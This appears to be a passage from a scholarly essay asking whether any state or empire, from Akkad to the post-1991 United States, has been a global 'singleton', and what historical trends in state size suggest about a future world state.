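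Watson places hegemony on a spectrum that runs from absolute independence to absolute empire, neither of which occurs in practice. Independent states make their own decisions at home and abroad, though alliances and trade constrain them. Under hegemony, the leading power determines their external relations to some extent but leaves them domestically independent. Under dominion, it also determines part of their internal government, as Augustus did in Herod's kingdom and Britain did in the Indian princely states. Under empire, it administers them directly. Watson discusses suzerainty between hegemony and dominion but finds it a vaguer idea, which can mean one state's political control over another, an overlordship that amounts to very little, or a hegemony that its members accept as legitimate.

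Other scholars define empire broadly enough to include much of what Watson calls dominion. In his 1986 book *Empires*, quoted by Wikisum, Michael Doyle defines an empire as a relationship in which one state has real control over how another society governs itself, officially or not. Watson classes the Soviet Union's relations with eastern Europe as dominion because the states there were formally independent, but by Doyle's definition those relations could well count as an empire.

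Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, look instead at how empires rule. They argue that an empire governs through intermediaries, such as local princes, and has a distinct bargain with each of its peripheries. For example, one province might supply soldiers and keep its own courts, while another pays tribute. Independent states that fear the strongest among them can join forces against it, which is known as balancing. In an empire, however, provinces with different bargains have different grievances, so the centre can turn them against one another.

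A universal empire rules, or claims the right to rule, the whole world known to it. The claim alone is enough, so an empire can be universal even while unconquered neighbours raid its frontier.

A singleton has no fixed place on Watson's spectrum, because the spectrum measures how much a centre controls now, while a singleton is defined by what the centre could control if it chose to. Bostrom's almost undetectable machine would leave nearly every decision to the communities beneath it, so daily life might look much as it does near the independent end. An empire that directly administered half the planet would be near the opposite end, but it would not be a singleton if the other half could resist it.

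### Five tests

The table below lists what each concept requires by definition, which may be more or less than a particular state has achieved.

| | Unipolarity | Hegemony | Universal empire | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worldwide scope** | Covers the whole system of states | Not required; can be regional | Claimed, if not achieved | Required, for everything within reach |
| **No independent rival** | No equal, but many independent states | Other states stay sovereign | Claimed, if not achieved | Required |
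| **Power to stop rivals arising** | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |
| **Control of taxation and territory** | Only at home | Only at home, with influence abroad | In the lands it rules | Required everywhere |
| **Ability to settle global coordination problems** | Not required | Partial, where others go along | In the lands it rules | Required |

One state can fit several of these descriptions or only one. Britain in 1900 ruled an empire in India but was not the only pole, because Germany, Russia and others were also great powers. A universal empire that actually ruled everyone and could put down any challenge would be a singleton. Only the definition of a singleton requires the ability to stop rivals from arising, and this is the requirement the United States has most clearly failed to meet.

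### The American nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The other major economies were in ruins, and according to Ikenberry and colleagues, the US share of world output was larger than that of any other leading state in modern history. If any state has ever been close to becoming a singleton, it was probably the United States in those years.

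Monteiro denies that the world was even unipolar then, because the Soviet Union had unquestioned superiority in conventional forces in Eurasia. The United States also had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. It could have destroyed several Soviet cities, but the Soviet army might have responded by occupying western Europe.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an attempt to prevent a nuclear arms race. The proposed international authority would have owned or managed the dangerous stages of nuclear production everywhere, inspected every country, and punished violators without any state having a veto. The United States would have given up its bombs only once these controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme while its rival was still armed. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, which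 would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The Americans could not impose their version, so the arms race went ahead.

The American nuclear monopoly did not bring control over territory. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads and railways to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States and its allies supplied the city by air for almost a year, because forcing a way through might have started a war. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Britain had secretly decided in January 1947 to build one, so the American lead did not deter even a close ally from seeking its own bomb.

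Even if the United States could have stopped the Soviet programme by starting and winning a war in 1946, it had only a chance of becoming a singleton. Victory would probably have required a long war and the occupation of the largest country on Earth. Until then, there would still have been a second top-level agency in Moscow.

### The United States after 1991

The Soviet collapse left the United States with no equal. Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that unipolarity was durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was American withdrawal from world affairs. Many observers had expected the American lead to be brief. In 2006 the United States accounted for 46 per cent of the world's military spending and more than a quarter of its output, according to Ikenberry and colleagues. Even so, it did not prevent North Korea's nuclear test that year.

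The American share of military spending has since fallen. SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm that tracks military budgets, puts it at 33 per cent for 2025, or $954 billion out of $2,887 billion. China came second with an estimated $336 billion, so the United States spent 2.8 times as much, down from 3.2 times in 2024. The American share fell by 4.3 percentage points in a year, but this exaggerates the change in the country's own strength, because it mainly cut military aid to other countries. The ten-year trend is more informative, with American spending rising by 11 per cent in real terms between 2016 and 2025 and Chinese spending by 62 per cent.

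In 2006 the rest of the world spent only slightly more on its militaries than the United States did, and in 2025 it spent twice as much as the United States. The two figures come from different editions of SIPRI's data, so this comparison is rough.

Spending shares also overstate what the United States could do at its peak, because nuclear weapons let a much weaker state deter a stronger one. Monteiro calls a state a major power if it has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war against any attacker. In 2011, he counted eight besides the United States, all of which had nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom.

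A small arsenal can be enough to deter an attack, as some invented figures show. Suppose the United States values defeating a certain country at 10 and avoiding the loss of one American city at 1,000. The expected loss from attacking then exceeds the gain if the chance of losing a city is above 1 per cent. If the country has 20 warheads, and each has a 5 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack and reaching a city, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. To bring this below 1 per cent, the United States would have to cut each warhead's chance to about 0.05 per cent, a hundredth of what it was. It might not manage that even if it spent a hundred times as much as the other country.

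The calculation assumes that the warheads succeed or fail independently, but one flaw in a command network might disable them all. Monteiro's list of American advantages includes a chance of destroying Russia's whole arsenal in a first strike, an idea two other scholars had put forward in 2006. But a chance of disarming one rival is much less than the ability to prevent any threat.

Even a country without nuclear weapons can limit American control. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran's military spending in the previous year was less than 1 per cent of that of the United States, by SIPRI's figures. *The Unipolar Delusion* (Gvalia and Lebanidze, 2026) recounts that the attackers degraded Iran's air defences and struck its nuclear facilities, but Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, with missiles, drones and mines. The strait reopened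 under a memorandum that the United States and Iran agreed in June, which left their underlying rivalry unresolved. A singleton could have reopened the strait without Iran's agreement.

### Does unipolarity persist?

Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, has called unipolarity "an anomaly" produced by the end of the Cold War, in remarks quoted in the Stimson Center's *An American Strategy for a Multipolar World*. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argue in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that the United States has become less dominant over twenty years but remains safely at the top. A reply, *The End of the American Era*, agrees that it is still the most powerful country but argues that Brooks and Wohlforth's own preferred indicators are evidence against unipolarity.

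Lind asked how strong a state has to be to count as a great power. She took an agreed list of the great powers between 1820 and 1990 and compared them with the leading state of their time. Many had only a quarter or a third of the leader's output and still competed with it vigorously. The Soviet Union competed with the United States for decades, although its output peaked at about 44 per cent of America's. China today exceeds the Soviet peak on most of Lind's measures, so she concludes that the world is bipolar. India and Russia fall far below the threshold for military spending, and Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*, still counts only the United States and China as great powers.

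Gvalia and Lebanidze agree that unipolarity is over, though they waver between calling its successor bipolar and multipolar. They also cite the analyst C. Raja Mohan, who disagrees and thinks the United States is still the only power able to shape the international system.

Much of this dispute is about which threshold to use, since the United States can be the strongest state in the world and still have a rival capable of a long contest with it. Lind's threshold seems the better guide, because it rests on what weaker rivals did in the past. It also shows how much more a singleton requires than unipolarity does. If a state with less than half of the leader's output can hold out for forty years, even a very large economic lead does not rule out a second top-level agency. None of these scholars suggests that the United States could now overrule China at will.

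Nuclear weapons may help a unipolar order last while preventing it from becoming a singleton. Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that unipolarity can be durable in a nuclear world. A state whose arsenal already guarantees its survival has less need to match the leader's army and navy, but the same arsenal also allows it to refuse the leader's orders.

### A singleton in all but name?

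These distinctions might seem unimportant if a hegemon were strong enough. If every government followed the leading state's rules for fifty years, disarmed when told to, and paid whatever it was asked, their citizens might notice no difference between this hegemony and a singleton.

A world in which other states obey a leading state can be a singleton only if they could not successfully defy it. If three of them could jointly build a nuclear arsenal within two years and the leading state could not stop them, the world is not a singleton, even if they obey because the rules suit them or because none has dared to approach the other two. It could be a singleton if inspectors would find the first enrichment plant and soldiers would dismantle it, whatever the three governments had agreed.

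This difference also limits what the leader can demand. If a state would lose 5 units by defying the leader, the leader cannot make it accept a demand that would make it lose more than 5. A hegemon has to stay within this limit, which may be one reason Watson found so much bargaining in the hegemonies he studied. If a new weapon reduced the loss from defiance to 2, the hegemon would have to drop every demand that would make the state lose more than 2, whereas a singleton could prevent anyone from building the weapon.

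Still, the objection holds in one kind of case. If no other state or group of states could break away, and the leading state could tax the others and move their borders, the leading state would be a singleton, even if diplomats still called the others sovereign.

The phrase "if they tried" needs limits. Almost any government would fall if all its subjects, including its soldiers, refused to obey at once. If that possibility counted, no government run by humans could be a singleton. It is more useful to count only the attempts people could organise, given how closely the regime watches them and how fast it can respond. This may be hard to judge for a hegemon that nobody has yet defied, but it is easier for the United States, because the Soviet Union, China and North Korea all built nuclear weapons against its wishes.

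## Why did no empire that claimed universal rule become a singleton?

For more than four thousand years, kings have claimed to rule the whole world. They made these claims to gods, subjects and foreign envoys, and the claims are poor evidence of what they controlled. Each of the empires below had at least one neighbour that could refuse its orders.

A singleton needs supremacy only within its own domain, which doesn't have to include places that nobody can reach. Rome could have been a singleton without knowing that America existed. But the powers outside these empires' control were well within their reach, and usually fought or traded with them.

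### Six claims and the powers outside them

Naram-Sin, who ruled the Mesopotamian city of Akkad around 2250 BC, called himself "king of the four quarters", meaning every region of the earth. His realm was about the size of modern Turkey. Egypt lay outside it, and he made a treaty of alliance with a local ruler in Elam, in what is now south-western Iran. Two centuries later Shu-Sin of Ur used the same title while building a long wall to keep out Amorite herders. An army from Elam captured Ur about 30 years later.

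In Virgil's *Aeneid*, Jupiter promises the Romans "empire without end". But Augustus, the emperor for whom Virgil wrote, chose to negotiate with the Parthian Empire in Iran to recover captured Roman standards. As Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) note in *The Balance of Power in World History*, even Rome, the standard example of an empire that dominated its whole world, had neighbours it did not control, from Pictish tribes in Scotland to the Parthians. The Sasanian rulers who replaced the Parthians had their own universal title, king of kings "of Iran and non-Iran", and one of them captured the Roman emperor Valerian in 260. A century later, the Roman and Sasanian rulers addressed each other as "brother" in their letters.

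Chinese emperors claimed authority over *tianxia*, "all under heaven". An ancient ode says that everything under heaven is the king's land. But in 200 BC the Xiongnu, a confederation of steppe nomads, surrounded the founder of the Han dynasty and his army. The Han then bought peace by sending the Xiongnu ruler a princess and yearly gifts of silk and food.

In 1246 the Mongol Great Khan Güyük wrote to Pope Innocent IV that all lands "from the rising of the sun to its setting" were subject to him, and ordered the Pope to come in person with the kings of Europe and submit. At the time, the Mongols had not conquered western Europe, Egypt, most of India or southern China, which was probably the richest country on Earth. They took southern China in 1279 but failed to take Egypt or Japan.

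In 1519 the chancellor of Charles V, the Habsburg ruler of Spain and much of Europe, told him that God had set him on the path to world monarchy. Charles's son Philip II added Portugal and its colonies, and a medal of the 1580s carried the motto "The world is not enough". In 1586 Spaniards in Manila proposed to conquer China with about 12,000 soldiers from Europe. But France, the Ottoman Empire and England stayed outside Philip's control, and Dutch rebels broke away from it. He also defaulted on his debts four times.

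Britain never officially claimed to rule the world, although a Canadian stamp of 1898 bore the words "We hold a vaster empire than has been". It came to rule about a quarter of the world's land, more than any state that had made the claim. Yet in 1922, when the empire was close to its greatest size, Britain agreed by treaty that the United States could have a battleship fleet as large as Britain's.

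### How large the largest empires were

Most of the areas in the table come from the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who began listing the areas of the largest empires in *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978). For *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997), he measured them again on historical maps, counting any territory that atlases show in one colour as one state. The populations are conventional estimates. The area and population in a row may refer to dates up to fifty years apart.

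| Empire | Approximate date | Area (million km²) | Share of land outside Antarctica | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Akkad** | 2250 BC | 0.8 | 0.6% | Unknown |
| **Achaemenid Persia** | 500 BC | 5.5 | 4% | 12% |
| **Han China** | 50 BC to AD 1 | 6 | 5% | 32% |
| **Rome** | AD 117 to 150 | 5 | 4% | 30% |
| **Mongol Empire** | 1300 | 24 | 18% | 31% |
| **Qing China** | 1800 | 14.7 | 11% | 37% |
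| **British Empire** | 1925 to 1938 | 35 | 26% | 23% |

None of these empires ruled even two fifths of humanity or much more than a quarter of the world's land. The Mongol figures are also misleading, because by 1300 the empire no longer had a single top-level agency. It had split into four states that sometimes fought one another.

Area is a poor measure of how many people an empire ruled. Taagepera estimates that in 800 the Islamic Caliphate had about 34 million people and Tang China about 50 million, although the Caliphate covered much more land. Spain, Portugal and all their colonies together had about 5 per cent of the world's people in 1600, while Ming China had about 28 per cent.

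The ancient population figures are very uncertain. A Chinese census in AD 2 counted nearly 60 million people, but estimates of the world's population then range from about 170 million to 400 million, so Han China's share could have been anywhere from 15 to 35 per cent, even if the census was exact. The table's shares for Han China and Rome add up to 62 per cent, but Scheidel (2009), in *Rome and China*, puts the two empires together at no more than half of humanity.

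Estimates for Persia vary even more. Guinness World Records credits it with 44 per cent of the world's people, nearly four times the share in the table. Taagepera relies heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The historian Sean Manning, commenting on Book and Sword's *The Population of the Achaemenid Empire*, objects that the atlas puts four times as many people in Greece as in Iraq in 400 BC. Iraq belonged to Persia, so such an error would make the empire look too small. Seshat's historical dataset *Polity Population* uses ranges, which are more prudent. For example, it gives 8,000 to 12,000 people for the early city of Susa.

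### Two Sons of Heaven

The treaty of Chanyuan, also spelled Shanyuan, shows how two rulers with universal titles could coexist. In 1004 the Song dynasty ruled most of China. The Liao dynasty of the Khitan, a people of nomadic origin, lay to its north, and its rulers also called themselves emperors. The two dynasties had long fought over a strip of land south of the passes near modern Beijing, which one earlier Chinese dynasty had given to the Liao and another had taken back.

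That autumn the Liao emperor and his mother, the Empress Dowager, invaded, and their army came within reach of the Song capital. The Song emperor Zhenzong went to the front at Chanyuan, where a Song arrow killed a leading Liao general. The Liao were deep in enemy territory, and neither side could be sure of winning.

The dynastic histories translated in Tsao's *Texts on Song-Liao Political Relations* differ on who first sought peace. According to the Song history, the Liao repeatedly asked for talks through Wang Jizhong. The Song secretly sent Wang a bow and arrow and asked him to negotiate, according to the Liao history. Tsao thinks details were altered in both accounts, especially the Song one, to protect each side's dignity.

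Zhenzong told his envoy, Cao Liyong, to give up no land but pointed out that the Han had once given silk and jade to the Xiongnu. When the Empress Dowager demanded the disputed land, Cao refused but suggested that gold and silk might help with the Liao's military costs. A Liao official replied that going home with only these would disgrace his countrymen. Cao warned that continuing the war would benefit neither state, and the Liao eventually accepted the gold and silk.

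The two emperors exchanged oath letters in January 1005. The Song would deliver 200,000 bolts of silk and 100,000 taels of silver (about four tonnes) to a border town every year. Each side would guard its own border, build no new fortifications or canals along it, hand back fugitives, and leave the other's crops alone. The emperors also agreed to become brothers. Zhenzong was the elder, and he was to call the Empress Dowager his aunt.

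This made the emperors nearly equal. Zhenzong had the senior place in the family, but he paid the Liao. Asia Society's *China's Liao Dynasty* notes that the Song had accepted diplomatic parity with the Liao, although the traditional Chinese view placed the Son of Heaven above all other rulers. According to Tsao, two Sons of Heaven now recognised each other for the first time in Chinese history.

No earthly authority could enforce the treaty. In his oath, the Liao emperor called on the gods to punish him if he broke it, and declared that whoever did so "will not be able to enjoy his state". The treaty lasted because both sides preferred peace on these terms to another war. When the Liao threatened war in 1042, the Song agreed to pay an extra 100,000 bolts of silk and 100,000 taels of silver a year. The peace ended only when the Song joined the Jurchen, a people from further north-east, in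 attacking the Liao. The Jurchen destroyed the Liao in 1125 and took the Song capital two years later.

By most estimates, the Song had more than ten times as many subjects as the Liao and, by 1100, perhaps a third of the world's population. Even so, they could not dictate terms to the Liao, let alone to the rest of the world. The emperor could compromise despite his universal title because his officials could describe the payments to the Liao as a gift when speaking to people at home.

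### Six recurring limits

The Song and the Liao stopped fighting partly because war far from home was expensive. Suppose an empire can field 100 units of strength at its capital but loses a tenth of what remains with every 300 kilometres its army marches. At 3,000 kilometres it can deliver only about 35 units, so a defender with 40 can hold out. If ships reduced the loss to 2 per cent per 300 kilometres, the empire could deliver about 82 units and would probably win. The historian A. H. M. Jones calculated from a Roman price edict of 301 that shipping grain from one end of the Mediterranean to the other cost less than carting it 75 miles. This helps to explain why Rome could hold the provinces around the sea but not Mesopotamia.

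Messages were also slow. Persian kings built relay stations with fresh horses, so riders could cover the roughly 2,500 kilometres from Sardis, near the Aegean, to Susa in little more than a week, while an ordinary traveller needed three months. Taagepera counts such relays among the innovations that made much larger empires possible from about 600 BC. But in Philip II's time an exchange of letters between Madrid and Manila usually took two years or more, so any order might rest on information a year out of date.

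Distant provinces needed governors who could act without waiting for orders, and this independence also let them act in their own interest. Suppose that four frontier governors each need an army of 30 to hold off invaders, and the emperor keeps 50 at the capital. The emperor can defeat any one governor but not two together. To be safe against all four, the emperor would need more than 120 at the capital, which taxpayers might be unable to support. In AD 68 and 69, Roman armies in Spain, on the Rhine and in the East each backed a different commander as emperor, and all three took power in Rome in turn.

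At times China divided provincial authority among three officials who watched one another, and empires also moved governors frequently. These methods made rebellion harder but probably also slowed the response to an invasion. The Tang dynasty instead let one general, An Lushan, command three frontier regions, and in 755 he rebelled and went on to take both capitals. Spanish officials in America resisted more mildly. They could use the formula "I obey but do not execute" to acknowledge a royal order and put off carrying it out.

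Even an emperor with loyal governors eventually died, and the succession was often disputed. Güyük died in 1248, less than two years after his letter reached the Pope, and the Mongols took three years to install a successor, Möngke. When Möngke died in 1259, two of his brothers fought a civil war over the throne. Partly for this reason, most of the Mongol army in Syria withdrew, and in 1260 the Mamluks of Egypt defeated the force that remained. Charles V avoided a civil war by dividing his lands between his son and his brother, but this ended any chance of one Habsburg ruling them all.

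Conquest also created new enemies. According to Kaufman and colleagues, an empire that annexes its neighbours meets peoples who were previously too far away to matter, and its pressure gives them a reason to form states of their own. The Xiongnu united under one leader soon after the first emperor of China drove them from their pastures in 215 BC. By the third century AD, small Germanic tribes along the Rhine had combined into larger confederations such as the Franks and the Alamanni. An empire could keep moving its frontier outwards, but each advance put the frontier further from the capital and required more governors.

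Finally, rivals copied whatever had made an empire strong, though this could take centuries. According to Taagepera, light cavalry transformed warfare in the Middle East around 600 BC but reached China only about 400 years later. Copying was faster between neighbours. The Dutch and the English used ocean-going ships to attack the Spanish and Portuguese empires, which such ships had helped create. Weak states could not always save themselves this way because, as Kaufman and colleagues point out, powerful people inside a state often resist reforms that would take away their privileges. A state could also overtake the one it copied. Shang Yang, whose reforms made the Chinese kingdom of Qin formidable, had earlier served in the rival kingdom of Wei.

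### Did rivals combine to stop them?

A common explanation for why no empire has ruled the world is that other states balance against the strongest by arming themselves and forming alliances. If balancing always worked, no state could dominate even its own region. Most of the evidence for this theory came from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon.

Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's book tests the theory elsewhere, with eight case studies by historians and political scientists. The cases include Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BC, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The editors also compare the results with a larger dataset on how power was distributed in past systems of states.

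The study defines hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, a stricter standard than the leadership the term usually implies. A system counts as mainly hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. An alliance counts as balancing only if it aims to stop the state that might come to dominate the system. The study also checks whether states tried to balance even where they failed, since the theory could be right about how states behave but wrong about the result.

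In these cases the result was hegemony "over and over again". Wohlforth and the book's other contributors, including Kang, concluded in an article the same year that their evidence "fatally undermines the widespread belief that balancing is a universal empirical law" (quoted in Kang 2013, *International Relations Theory and East Asian History*). Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four recent books on the subject and agreed that a balance of power is not the normal condition of international relations.

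States often fail to balance against a rising power because each would rather leave the work to others, just as they fail to clean up a shared sea. They may also be unsure which rival is the real danger, and the rising power can bribe some of them to stay out. Qi Haixia finds in *Balancing in Ancient China* that Chinese kingdoms balanced successfully against Wei and Qi when these were strong, but failed against Qin. Qin conquered the others one after another and took Qi last, in 221 BC, after Qi had stood aside while its neighbours fell. Hui (2005) argues that China and Europe went through similar processes with opposite results, so neither Europe's division nor China's unification was inevitable.

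*The End of Balance-of-Power Theory* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2009) comments on the test. Wohlforth and colleagues replied that balance-of-power scholarship includes so many contradictory hypotheses that nobody could test it as a whole. This defends their choice to test one version, but it also limits what they can reject. They refute the claim that balancing is a universal law, but states may still balance under particular conditions.

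Smaller states may also have reasons to accept a stronger one's lead. Kang describes border talks in the early 18th century between Qing China and Korea, in which the Koreans stopped resisting once the Chinese envoy produced an imperial decree. The Qing made no threat, so Kang attributes the result to a shared belief in the emperor's authority. But a Qing army had forced Korea to submit in 1637, and the Koreans presumably remembered this. Korea also kept its own king, army and laws, so even when it deferred to the emperor, he had much less control over it than a singleton would.

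These findings make the absence of a singleton more puzzling, because balancing cannot fully explain it. Assyria, Rome and Qin overcame most of their regional rivals and still did not rule the world. Distance, delegation and disputed successions limited what they could do with their victories, and they then faced peoples outside the original contest. Balancing does help explain particular failures, such as those of the Habsburgs, who never overcame their regional rivals.

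### Why Rome had no successor in Europe

At its height, the Roman Empire ruled about four fifths of Europeans. Since its fall in the west, no state has ruled much more than a fifth of them for long. In China, by contrast, dynasties repeatedly reunited most of the population. The historian Walter Scheidel tries to explain this difference in *Escape from Rome* (2019).

Scheidel argues that Rome's rise depended on unusual conditions. Italy lay at the edge of the older rival states of the eastern Mediterranean, so no great power interfered while Rome was growing. Rome made its defeated neighbours supply soldiers, so it had far more men than its enemies. Once it controlled the sea, it could move armies and grain cheaply, and no rival fleet could threaten its core. No later European state had all these advantages at once.

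Scheidel then considers the rulers who might have rebuilt the empire, including Justinian, the Arab caliphs, Charlemagne, the medieval German emperors, the Mongols, the Habsburgs and Napoleon. For each, he asks how much of history would have had to go differently for the attempt to succeed, and he usually concludes that a great deal would. The Habsburgs, for example, would have needed to overcome France, the Ottomans and the Protestant princes, and then hold on to what they had won.

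Part of the explanation is that the kings who succeeded Rome in much of western Europe let its tax system decay and rewarded their warriors with land. Land gave a warrior his own income and followers, so he could bargain with the king or defy him. Bishops, towns and assemblies of nobles also gained power of their own, so a conqueror who defeated a king still had to deal with all of them. Chinese dynasties more often restored a central bureaucracy that counted households and taxed them.

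Scheidel also stresses geography. Mountains and seas divide Europe into several fertile regions, while northern China has one great plain that could support a dominant state. China also bordered the steppe, whose mounted armies gave Chinese rulers a reason to maintain a large state and sometimes conquered all of China. Most of western Europe was too far from the steppe for these armies to have either effect.

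Geography cannot be a complete explanation, since Rome united much of the same divided landscape. Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography in their cases. For example, the Aegean hindered the Persians, but the Romans used the whole Mediterranean as a transport route. Scheidel can reply that geography made a European empire unlikely but not impossible, and that Rome was the exception. The argument about taxation seems stronger to me because taxation changed when Rome fell.

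Even if Justinian had recovered every province Rome had lost, his empire would not have been a singleton, because he would still have had to negotiate with Persia.

### Which limits were technological?

Technology has removed much of the difficulty of exerting power over long distances. A radio signal can reach any point on Earth in a fraction of a second, and a missile can do so in under an hour. But rivals can use the same technology. In the example of the marching army, losing less strength over distance favours the stronger side, because more of its strength reaches the enemy. But if both sides have nuclear missiles, the weaker one can strike the stronger one's capital, which no frontier tribe could do to Rome at the height of its power.

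The frontier limited an empire only while there were peoples beyond it. An empire that ruled all of Earth would have no outside neighbours unless settlements in space became independent. Rivals' copying of an empire's methods matters most before a singleton forms. After that, no independent rival is left to copy them, though the singleton must still stop its own subjects from using those methods against it.

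Succession disputes arise partly because rulers die. A ruling council can replace its members one at a time, and a machine might never need an heir. But the council still has to agree on new members, and somebody or something has to approve each change to the machine. Better technology could make these transfers of authority less frequent or more orderly, but it could eliminate them only if the ruler never changed.

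Whatever the technology, a ruler that could not make every decision itself would have to delegate, and an agent with enough freedom to deal with the unexpected may use it against the ruler. Surveillance would make this harder to hide, and Shulman's loyal copies would have less reason to try it, but the ruler would still depend on whoever did the watching or the copying. Distance would make the problem worse again if a singleton spread to other stars, because a governor at even the nearest one would wait over eight years for an answer to a question.

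## Does the long growth of political units point to a singleton?

The largest states today are far bigger than those of five thousand years ago, though no empire has ruled the world. Bostrom treats this growth as evidence for the singleton hypothesis, the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not.

People lived first in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have since added multinational organisations, regional alliances and other international bodies. The historical argument is that if social organisation keeps moving to higher levels, it should end with a single organisation for the whole world.

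The hypothesis sets no deadline, so a few more centuries without a singleton would not refute it. It would be false if humanity and its descendants died out before forming one, or scattered into independent groups that nobody could ever bring together. Bostrom also thinks a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could produce a singleton. The trend matters because it might lead to one even without such a breakthrough.

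### Counting political units

In a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Carneiro estimated that the world had about half a million independent political units around 1500 BC, most of them single villages. Since then, larger units have absorbed villages faster than new villages have split off, and by 2005 only 193 units remained.

Carneiro explains the decline by war and geography. The Kuikuru of the Brazilian Amazon, whom he first visited in 1953, lived in one independent village of about 145 people. Their farming yielded more for the same land or labour than that of the Inca, who had an empire of some ten million, so productive farming alone does not create states. Villages fought one another in both Amazonia and Peru. The losers in Amazonia could move away and clear another patch of forest, but those on the Peruvian coast lived in narrow valleys surrounded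 by desert, and once the land was full they had to stay and submit. The winners built chiefdoms, which conquered one another until some became kingdoms.

By this reasoning, the whole Earth now resembles a Peruvian valley, because people who lose a war have no empty land to move to. But the winners must be able to conquer the losers, and nuclear weapons can prevent that. Carneiro told an interviewer that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. If he is right, and no one can conquer a nuclear power, the process behind the trend may stop well before it produces a world state. Self-sufficient settlements in space would also once again give the losers somewhere to go.

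In 1978 Carneiro projected that the number of political units would fall to one around 2300. The decline would have to become much faster for that to happen. By his later figures, the number halved about every 310 years between 1500 BC and 2005, and at that rate 193 units would become one around 4350. In the interview he said only that a world state, if it came, would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands".

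### Taagepera's curves

A simple count of states gives Monaco the same weight as Russia. Taagepera instead calculates an "effective number" of states by squaring each state's share of the world's land, adding up the squares, and dividing 1 by the total. If one of 51 states held half the land and the other fifty held 1 per cent each, the effective number would be about 3.9. Small states hardly affect the result, which is helpful because many small ancient states left no record.

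Measured by land, the effective number fell from perhaps a million before the first states to 24 in 1995. Measured by population, it fell from about a thousand to 15. Taagepera fitted a curve with a constant rate of decline to each series, where *t* is the year AD:

- By land: *N* = 1300*e*^(−0.0019*t*)
- By population: *N* = 31*e*^(−0.0008*t*)

The first curve reaches 1 around the year 3800 and the second around 4300. A state with all the world's land would also have all its people, so the curves should reach 1 together. When they are made to do so, the date is about 4000. The historical values for land vary by up to a factor of ten on either side of the curve, and Taagepera infers that even a short-lived world state is highly unlikely before about 2600.

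Taagepera also reports earlier projections by Raoul Naroll, Carneiro and Louis Marano. Peregrine, Ember and Ember's *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (2004) used a different kind of evidence. It coded the political integration of 289 archaeological traditions and found that integration had followed a quadratic curve over the past 12,000 years.

| Projection | What it extends | Date of a world state |
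|---|---|---|
| **Naroll, 1967** | Sizes of historical empires | 50 per cent chance by 2200 |
| **Carneiro, 1978** | Number of independent units | About 2300 |
| **Marano, 1973** | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| **Taagepera, 1997** | Effective number by land | About 3800 |
| **Taagepera, 1997** | Effective number by population | About 4300 |
| **Peregrine and colleagues, 2004** | Political integration | Likely by 5000 |

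The earliest and latest projected dates are 2,800 years apart, more than half the time since the first states appeared. They differ partly because some projections give the date when a world state becomes as likely as not, while others give a date by which it will probably exist.

The population curve is more relevant to a singleton than the area curve, since people are harder to rule than empty land, but it is the weaker of the two. It gives an effective number of about 29 for AD 100, compared with an actual figure of about 5, and about 6 for 1995, compared with an actual 15. As Taagepera acknowledges, the effective number measured by population has shown no lasting decline since AD 100. The largest states kept growing in area partly by taking thinly populated land, such as the Mongolian steppe, the Australian desert and northern Canada. Apart from Antarctica, no unclaimed land is left,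 so a state can now grow only by taking land from another state or merging with one.

The growth was also less steady than smooth curves suggest. Taagepera finds three sudden increases in the size of states, around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600, and links them to the first cities, better methods of governing at a distance, and modern technology. If AI caused a fourth, a world state might arrive much sooner than the curves predict. Naroll's forecast shows the opposite mistake, which is to assume that present states will last. He expected the world always to have at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union broke up 24 years after his forecast.

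### More states and more cooperation

The anthropologist Paul Roscoe argued in 2004 that forecasts of this kind depend on how the forecaster defines unification and political units. Taagepera, for example, treats Canada and Australia as British until they joined the United Nations in 1945, although both had long governed themselves. This helps produce his lowest effective number of political units by land area, 9 in 1925. Roscoe also pointed out that power can rest on different kinds of resources, so there may be several kinds of global unification. The world might, for instance, adopt a single currency in 2200 and still have a hundred armies in 4000.

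The number of states has grown in recent times. United Nations membership rose from 51 in 1945 to 193 in 2011. Some of that rise came from existing countries that joined late, as Switzerland did in 2002, but the end of the colonial empires and the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia created dozens of new states. According to *Nationalism and the puzzle of reversing state size* (Cederman, Girardin and Muller-Crepon, 2023), states grew larger for centuries, then began to shrink in the late nineteenth century. *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*, by Cederman, Girardin and colleagues, reports that their average size halved during the twentieth century. Cederman and his colleagues attribute this mainly to nationalism, the demand that each nation have its own state. Nationalism can also unite territories, as it did in Italy and Germany, but it gives separate nations no reason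 to merge.

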